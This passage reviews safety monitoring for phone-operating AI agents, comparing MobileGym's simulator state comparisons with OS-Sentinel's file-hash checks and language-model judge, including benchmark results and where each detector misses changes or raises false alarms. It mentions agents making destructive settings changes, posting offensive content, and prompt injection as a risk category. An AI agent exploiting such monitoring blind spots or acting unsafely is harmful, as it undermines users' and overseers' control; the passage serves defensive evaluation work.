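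The simulator may also omit some consequences of a change. Wu and colleagues describe how airplane mode switches off the simulated radios, but not how each app behaves afterwards. Slow connections and other server behaviour are also missing unless someone adds them. The controller operates the phone through the browser, so turning off a simulated USB debugging switch would not disconnect the controller. On a real phone controlled through adb, turning off USB debugging would break the connection.

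To test whether training carried over to a real phone, Wu and colleagues ran the model before and after training on a Redmi Note 12 Turbo. They started with the 67 test tasks on which at least one version had done reasonably well in the simulator, then dropped eight because the action was irreversible or they could not recreate the starting state on the phone. On the remaining 59, the success rate rose from 32.2% (19 tasks) to 72.9% (43 tasks). In the simulator, it had risen from 33.9% to 76.7%, so 95.1% of the gain carried over to the phone.

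This is good evidence that the model learned something useful outside the simulator, but the totals match closely partly because errors cancelled out. MobileGym (2026) reports that on 18 tasks that both the trained and untrained models usually passed in the simulator, the untrained model scored 95.8% there and 61.1% on the phone. On the 23 tasks where training had helped most, it scored 2.2% in the simulator and 17.4% on the phone. Choosing tasks by their simulator scores would produce some of this pattern by itself. Many simulated tasks also require the agent to enter its answer in a form, while the phone versions do not.

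The results on the 59 tasks are weak evidence about the other 189, on which both versions had mostly failed in the simulator. Wu and colleagues tried 15 of those 189 on the phone, and both versions failed all 15.

The phone test measured only task success because nothing on the Redmi could fully compare device states. Even success was hard to judge from screenshots. A manual review found that one model misjudged 12 of the 118 runs, and a second model also made 12 errors. Nobody has shown that an agent's side-effect rate in MobileGym predicts its rate on a real phone.

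### Recording state on Android

OS-Sentinel, first published in October 2025, applies state checks to real Android software. Sun and colleagues built an environment called MobileRisk-Live around an emulated Pixel 6a. At each step it records the screenshot, the accessibility tree, the agent's action and a trace of the system's state. The trace covers details that may never appear on the screen, including the size, owner and modification time of system files.

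To compare these details quickly, the recorder combines them into a hash, a short code that changes if any of the inputs change. Let F be the file details at step t. The hash is

h(t) = SHA256(F(t))

where SHA256 is a standard hash function. If h(t) and h(t+1) differ, something in the monitored files changed during that step. One of Sun and colleagues' examples is a changed settings file that neither the screenshot nor the accessibility tree reveals.

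Tapping airplane mode could trigger this check if the file that stores the setting is monitored. Changing a stored 0 to a 1 would leave the file's size the same but update its modification time. Turning airplane mode off would update that time again, so the check could catch a temporary change that MobileGym would miss by comparing only the start and end states. Checking at every step also narrows down which action was responsible. However, the hash does not identify which setting changed, so changing the screen brightness could trigger the same alarm. Sun and colleagues do not report a test with airplane mode.

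### Rules plus a model's judgement

The hash check is part of what Sun and colleagues call the Formal Verifier, which also searches on-screen text for sensitive words and for patterns such as credit card numbers. The verifier flags a step if the hash changes or if the words and patterns it finds add up to a high enough risk score.

The other half of OS-Sentinel, the Contextual Judge, is a language model that usually works from screenshots and the agent's actions. It looks for risks that rules cannot capture, such as an agent sending something offensive. In the standard "strict" mode, OS-Sentinel flags a run if either half does, while "consensus" mode requires both to flag it.

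Sun and colleagues tested the system on MobileRisk, a set of 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe. Half of the safe runs are corrected versions of unsafe ones, so a detector cannot do well just by recognising risky-looking tasks. The ten risk categories include privacy violations, prompt injection and destructive operations. None specifically covers accidental settings changes, although destructive operations include serious system misconfigurations.

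The table compares the model judge alone with the full system when the judge reads each run in blocks of consecutive steps. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe runs caught.

| Model used as judge | Judge alone: accuracy / F1 | OS-Sentinel: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.4% / 54.8% | 57.4% / 65.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 57.4% / 56.3% | 58.3% / 65.3% |
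| GPT-4o mini | 57.8% / 36.8% | 61.8% / 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% / 56.0% | 60.8% / 66.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% / 57.1% | 71.7% / 73.0% |

Most of these gains are less impressive than they look. Because half the runs are unsafe, a detector that flagged every run would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. Only the version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly beats that F1. For the other models, adding the rules mostly produced more alarms, which raised F1 but barely changed accuracy. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and a current model might do better.

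Even the best version raised many false alarms. Its two scores imply that it caught about 78 of the 102 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 34 of the 102 safe ones. Most recorded runs had 5 to 12 steps. At the same rate per step, a 500-step exploration would produce about 25 false alarms.

OS-Sentinel was also poor at locating the step at which a run became unsafe. Its best score was 31.4 out of 100, under a rule that gives full marks for identifying the exact step or correctly passing a safe run, and partial marks for being one or two steps off. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 50, because half the runs are safe. A developer who wanted to discard only the steps after an accident could not rely on OS-Sentinel.

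Sun and colleagues also tested 104 of the instructions live, running the detector while the agent acted. They tried three judges, not including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy ranged from 56.6% to 60.4%, compared with 60.6% to 62.7% on recordings of the same tasks.

### Requested changes and false alarms

Some of the false alarms come from the lack of a list like MobileGym's. In one example, a user asked the agent to clear an app's cache to free up space. When the agent did so, the files changed, and the Formal Verifier flagged a destructive operation. The Contextual Judge may also have difficulty telling a requested change from an accident, because its published prompts do not include the user's request.

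Consensus mode removes some of these alarms but misses too much. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, it lowered F1 from 70.2% to 52.8%. The loss could be worse for settings changes, because a file check might detect the tap on airplane mode and the judge might then reject the alarm because nothing on the screen looks dangerous.

The table compares how the two methods would handle several changes. Except for the cache example, the entries are inferred from the methods' designs rather than from tests.

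| Change | MobileGym, comparing start and end | OS-Sentinel's file check |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane mode left on | Detects it and names the setting | Can detect a change if it monitors the right file, but does not name the setting |
| Airplane mode turned on, then fully reversed | Misses it | Can detect both changes |
| Per-app network restriction | Detects it only if the simulator includes the setting | Can detect it only if the restriction alters a monitored file |
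| Cache cleared at the user's request | Accepts it if the task's list allows it | Raises a false alarm |
| Comment posted on a real service | Cannot occur, because the apps are simulated | May miss it, since the change is on a server |

The recorder may also have less access on an ordinary phone than on an emulator. Sun and colleagues write that apps can get the necessary details through standard Android interfaces, with the user's permission and without root access. They recorded some runs on physical phones, but the procedure they describe for those runs covers screenshots, the structure of the screen and the agent's actions, not system files. They note that the method would be harder to apply to iPhones, which give outside software less access to the system's state.

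On Android, a controller could check a known list of settings without using the hash. It could read each value through adb before and after every action, then subtract the expected changes, as MobileGym does. An alarm would show which setting changed and which action changed it, and changes the user requested would not trigger one. For settings not on the list, a hash of the system files could serve as a backup that prompts a closer look.
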